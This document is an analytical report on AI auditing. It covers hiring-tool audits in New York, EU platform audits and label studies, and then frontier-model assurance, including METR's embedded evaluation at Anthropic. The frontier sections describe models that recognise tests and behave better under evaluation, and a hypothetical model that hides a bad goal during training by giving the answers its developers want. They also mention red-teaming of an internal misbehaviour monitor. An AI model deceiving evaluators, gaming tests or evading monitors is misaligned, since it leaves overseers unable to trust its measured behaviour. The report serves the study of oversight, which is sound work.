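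Some audits barely involved the tool. The law allows "test data" where there are too few real applicants, and at least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would make almost any tool look fair. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. A lenient auditor would produce this pattern, but so would a strict one whose clients publish only the audits they pass.

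The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the test calls the staff made to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached DCWP.

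Writing for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline advised one test caller to take the complaint to the employer. DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because a breach of this law usually looks the same as an exemption and most of the test complaints were misdirected. The department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

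Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote, but that may change. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a better-funded DCWP under a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

The four-fifths rule also features in *Risky Analysis* (2023), the World Privacy Forum review that is the source of the British government's figure of up to 38 per cent. Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon examined 18 AI governance tools, including frameworks and guidance as well as software, so the figure corresponds to seven tools. Their objections included the use of software that applies the four-fifths rule outside the American employment law it came from, and the use of SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for explaining a model's output, which can mislead.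 Such a review can identify doubtful advice, but it can't establish whether anyone followed the advice or was harmed.

### The first European platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids one weakness of the New York law because the largest platforms and search engines can't decide for themselves that they need no audit, but they still choose and pay the auditor. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), which argues that the reports show the habits of financial auditing throughout.

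Before the first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) appeared, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) feared in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that traditional auditors would set standards that excluded the more ambitious methods researchers had developed for testing algorithms. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the reports and found them "not very ambitious". Auditors left gaps he considered illegitimate, and they seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess the wider risks of recommender systems.

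The prediction looks right so far, but the reports can't establish that the accounting firms are the cause. Other auditors did only two of the 19 audits, so there is almost nothing to compare the firms' audits with. The audits were also everyone's first attempt, under a new law with little guidance.

The clearest evidence of inconsistency comes from audits of a narrow duty, which requires platforms to give users a way to declare that a post is advertising. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the reports on eight platforms popular with influencers and found that the auditors had judged all eight compliant, though they apparently understood the duty differently and checked it more or less rigorously. For example, an auditor could write "compliant" after confirming only that a button exists, while another might first test whether it works. All eight platforms may have complied, but a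 reader can't rank them or know how thoroughly each was checked.

Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* finds similar variation in how auditors dealt with recommender systems, and criticizes platforms and auditors for disclosing too little about their data, metrics and methods. *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a law review article on the audit reports for nineteen platforms and search engines, discusses compliance problems that the auditors identified and their difficulty in verifying what platforms publish about their own conduct. All these studies rely on what auditors chose to write down, so a careful auditor who reports briefly would look worse in them than a careless one who writes at length.

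### Whether labels raise trust

None of this establishes that anyone is fooled. For that, researchers have to measure what people believe when they see a label.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of labels on trust through 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people. A certification label increased people's stated trust in AI and their willingness to use it, more so when the stakes were higher. Interviewees thought a label could ease their worries about privacy more readily than their worries about a model's performance. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that seals made no general difference to trust, but raised it among participants who trusted the institution that issued them.

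These results fit part of the critics' argument, since a label can raise trust among people who have not seen the work behind it. But neither study compared a rigorous check with a lax one behind the same label, which would test manufactured trust most directly. Changing only the check would reveal little, because participants who saw identical labels could not tell the audits apart. A better experiment would also give some participants details of the audit, including who paid for it, which groups the auditor tested and what data were missing. If these details lowered trust in the lax audit but not in the rigorous one, the remedy would be disclosure. If they didn't change trust in either, publishing more detail would do little good, at least for ordinary users. Surveys are also weak evidence about procurement officers, who have contracts to sign and may consult lawyers.

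### Audits that nobody commissioned

The best evidence that audits can improve products comes from auditors who had no client. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ identified a person's sex from a photograph. The products misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the paper named the companies. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft, from 34.5 to 4.1 per cent for Face++ and from 34.7 to 17.0 per cent for IBM.

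They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, and found that these misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women respectively. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment led the three named companies to improve, but it isn't conclusive. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos on the same test a year earlier, so they may have been improving too, from a higher error rate. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, and might have improved more on that set of photographs than on others.

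Researchers without a client can also question what the system is for. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, it underestimated Black patients' needs. Predicting something closer to need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. An auditor hired to check whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately could have approved it.

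However, outside testing depends on access. Anyone could pay to use the face-analysis products and send them photographs. An outsider testing a hiring tool the same way would have to submit hundreds of fake applications and would still not see the scores, so the researchers in New York mostly had to study the audits instead of the tools.

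## Why frontier models are harder to assure than deployed narrow systems

The auditors in New York at least knew what to measure. A hiring tool ranks applicants, and anyone with the data can work out how often it picks each group. A frontier model has no single task. It may draft a lawyer's contract and answer a teenager's questions about medication, and its error rate on contracts is a poor guide to how well it answers medical questions. It also isn't clear what counts as an error, since the same instructions for breaking into a computer network may help its owner fix a weakness or help a thief get in.

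The risk also depends on how the company safeguards the model. It may block some requests, watch for misuse and guard the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Two companies with the same model could therefore present very different risks. An employer's conduct matters with a hiring tool too, but the worst outcome there is that people miss jobs they deserved, while one successful attack with a frontier model's help could be far worse.

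An auditor can still assure one narrow use of a frontier model. For example, a hospital that wants summaries of patient notes can check a sample of summaries against the notes, much as it would with any other software. It is harder to assure the model for everything else people might do with it.

### What a clean test result establishes

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for a prohibited behaviour in 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.001, so the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A rate close to that bound would still mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the evaluator would need about three million trials without a failure.

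A model that fails once in 10,000 uses would still have about a three in four chance of getting through the test of 3,000 trials with no failures. Over a million uses, it would then fail about 100 times. An employer could accept that rate in a hiring tool, but few people would accept it if each failure were a usable plan for a biological weapon. Attackers also search for wording that works, rather than picking requests at random, and may share what they find, so the model can fail much more often for them than for ordinary users.

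All this assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the model recognises 2,700 of the 3,000 trials as tests (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use. Then only the other 300 are evidence about real use, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. An evaluator who didn't know the model had recognised the tests would still report 1 in 1,000.

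An experiment that Transluce reported in August 2026 bears indirectly on the difficulty of assuring frontier models. As Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers gave frontier models the same underlying tasks and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical.

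Employees of AI companies run many of the tests, so a model that recognises them and is more careful with them will look a little safer in testing than in use, even if it doesn't recognise the test itself. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models, which takes away one way of catching the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in general.

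Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Sampling is also better suited to finding common faults than rare and severe ones, since 3,000 ordinary conversations might not contain a single attempt to build a weapon.

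### Risks before release

METR argued in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that testing a model just before release can be too late. A thief could steal the weights of an unreleased model, and the company's own staff may already be using it to write code and run experiments. A model with a tendency to sabotage such work could do so before any outside tester examines it.

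The safety lab Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model comes too late. Suppose a model with a bad goal worked out during training that its answers would shape what it became, and protected the goal by giving the answers its developers wanted. It would reach its testers with that goal intact. The evidence would be in its training records, which an outsider with access only to the finished model never sees.

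That is an argument for examining training as well, but an unfinished model changes from week to week, so a result can be out of date before anyone has written it up. The evaluator must also see how the company trains its models, which is what companies most want to keep from rivals.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes what an adequate outside audit would involve. An auditor would verify a developer's claims and assess its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole company, including its computer security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The auditor would state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions changed.

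The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much of the company's information the auditor has to take on trust. Anyone reading the audit has to take at least as much on trust.

AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. A reader must assume that the information was accurate and that no problem elsewhere in the company, such as poor security, invalidates the result. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. The reader no longer has to assume that there are no such problems elsewhere in the company, but must still assume that the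 company didn't hide or falsify anything important.

At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted, but they would still need some faith in the company's honesty, because only AAL-4 audits could rule out deception serious enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet, so every audit of a frontier developer currently assumes the company is broadly honest, even though audits would be most useful when the company is dishonest. METR conceded in 2025 that its review practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

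An AAL-1 assessment can depend heavily on trusting the developer, as one conventional pre-release test shows. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

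### METR at Anthropic

The main trial of a more ambitious approach began in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed that embedded evaluators check that it did. These evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions.

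Krywko reports that Amodei's terms let Anthropic redact information that was proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but barred it from removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The new terms were a clear improvement on paper. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review, yet Anthropic redacted nothing. But the three METR researchers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to disclose. Anthropic removed much more when METR had much greater access.

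The larger assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it started before the October announcement. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to them.

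METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Part of the evidence was an index combining the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, but warned that the gains might not extend to messier work that is hard to grade.

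METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR listed which important pieces of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

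The access revealed something that no outside test of a model could have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions may have been literally true, but readers of the public one would have assumed a smaller speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

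### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors in November, including Goodfire. Anthropic also uses more than one assessor, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations. Using several assessors makes a company less dependent on one group's judgment or friendships. But each assessor may see only one part of the company, leaving none with enough information to judge it as a whole, as AAL-2 would require.

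Some outside work at OpenAI had already produced results that were easier to use than an estimate of acceleration. In October METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving models and found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. The company can reproduce and fix a vulnerability even if the public doesn't trust the people who found it, though the public still has to trust the company to fix it.

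### The case against embedding

Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point, saying that after Friday drinks the staff become almost friends. Yet he also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are as useless to them as none. These demands conflict, since the auditors who learn most from the staff are likely to be those who know them best. METR's finding about the August report suggests that eleven weeks at Anthropic had not made it timid, but that is a short time for capture to happen, and METR already knew many people there.

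Gyges objects more bluntly that METR is too small. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and he doubts that more than a few of them evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. This is a good reason to doubt that METR could monitor the whole company, but a weaker objection to an investigation of one question, for which fifteen well-chosen interviews may be enough. Chiodo would set a high standard even for such an investigation, because he thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team.

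Gyges also rejects Amodei's comparison with the supervisors that some governments place inside banks, because those supervisors work for the state and a bank can't opt out of them. He is right about the difference in power. Amodei's arrangement could start within weeks, without waiting for a legislature, but it can also end that quickly.

The hardest dispute is over redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Anthropic replies that some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it prefers to let outsiders see the information and publish reasoned conclusions. A company with no right to redact would probably show its evaluators much less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued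 that the redacted details could show other labs how to speed up.

That argument is hard to assess because someone might want to keep the details from Anthropic's rivals either to avoid a race between AI companies or to protect Anthropic's profits. Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An evaluator who has seen the hidden text can at least say whether the stated reason is sound. METR (2025) did so in an earlier review, finding the redactions to one of Anthropic's risk reports justified on balance. On Brinsa's reading, METR recorded the company's reason in November 2026 without endorsing it.

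### What readers have to take on trust

The published benchmark analysis by itself supports only the conclusion that Anthropic has sped up by somewhere between a little and a lot. METR's narrower judgment, that the rate has about doubled, also draws on evidence the public can't see. A reader who accepts it is trusting that METR weighed that evidence well and that Anthropic supplied honest scores for its unreleased models.

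METR's record gives some reason to accept the first assumption. In May, METR (2026) publicly argued that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. An evaluator that only wanted to please would have kept quiet about both that weakness and the gap between the two August reports. METR also disclosed that its team was not unanimous about the doubling.

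The doubling itself is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic may not have much wanted to suppress that finding. Amodei had already cited AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down, and the company was about to sell shares to investors, some of whom might welcome faster progress.

METR's record does not support the second assumption, because an honest evaluator can still pass on a company's false numbers. To check them, the evaluators would have needed to run at least some of the benchmarks themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, which makes even this check less reliable.

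Trust in the November assessment can therefore be justified, but mostly indirectly, by METR's past conduct. The public would have better grounds for trust if someone chosen by neither Anthropic nor METR could read the full version. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the redacted material.

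A committee of the British House of Commons has asked to see the redacted material. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Members of Parliament would need technical advisers to interpret the material, and the public would have to trust the committee as well as METR. But unlike METR, the committee doesn't depend on Anthropic's permission for its next piece of work.
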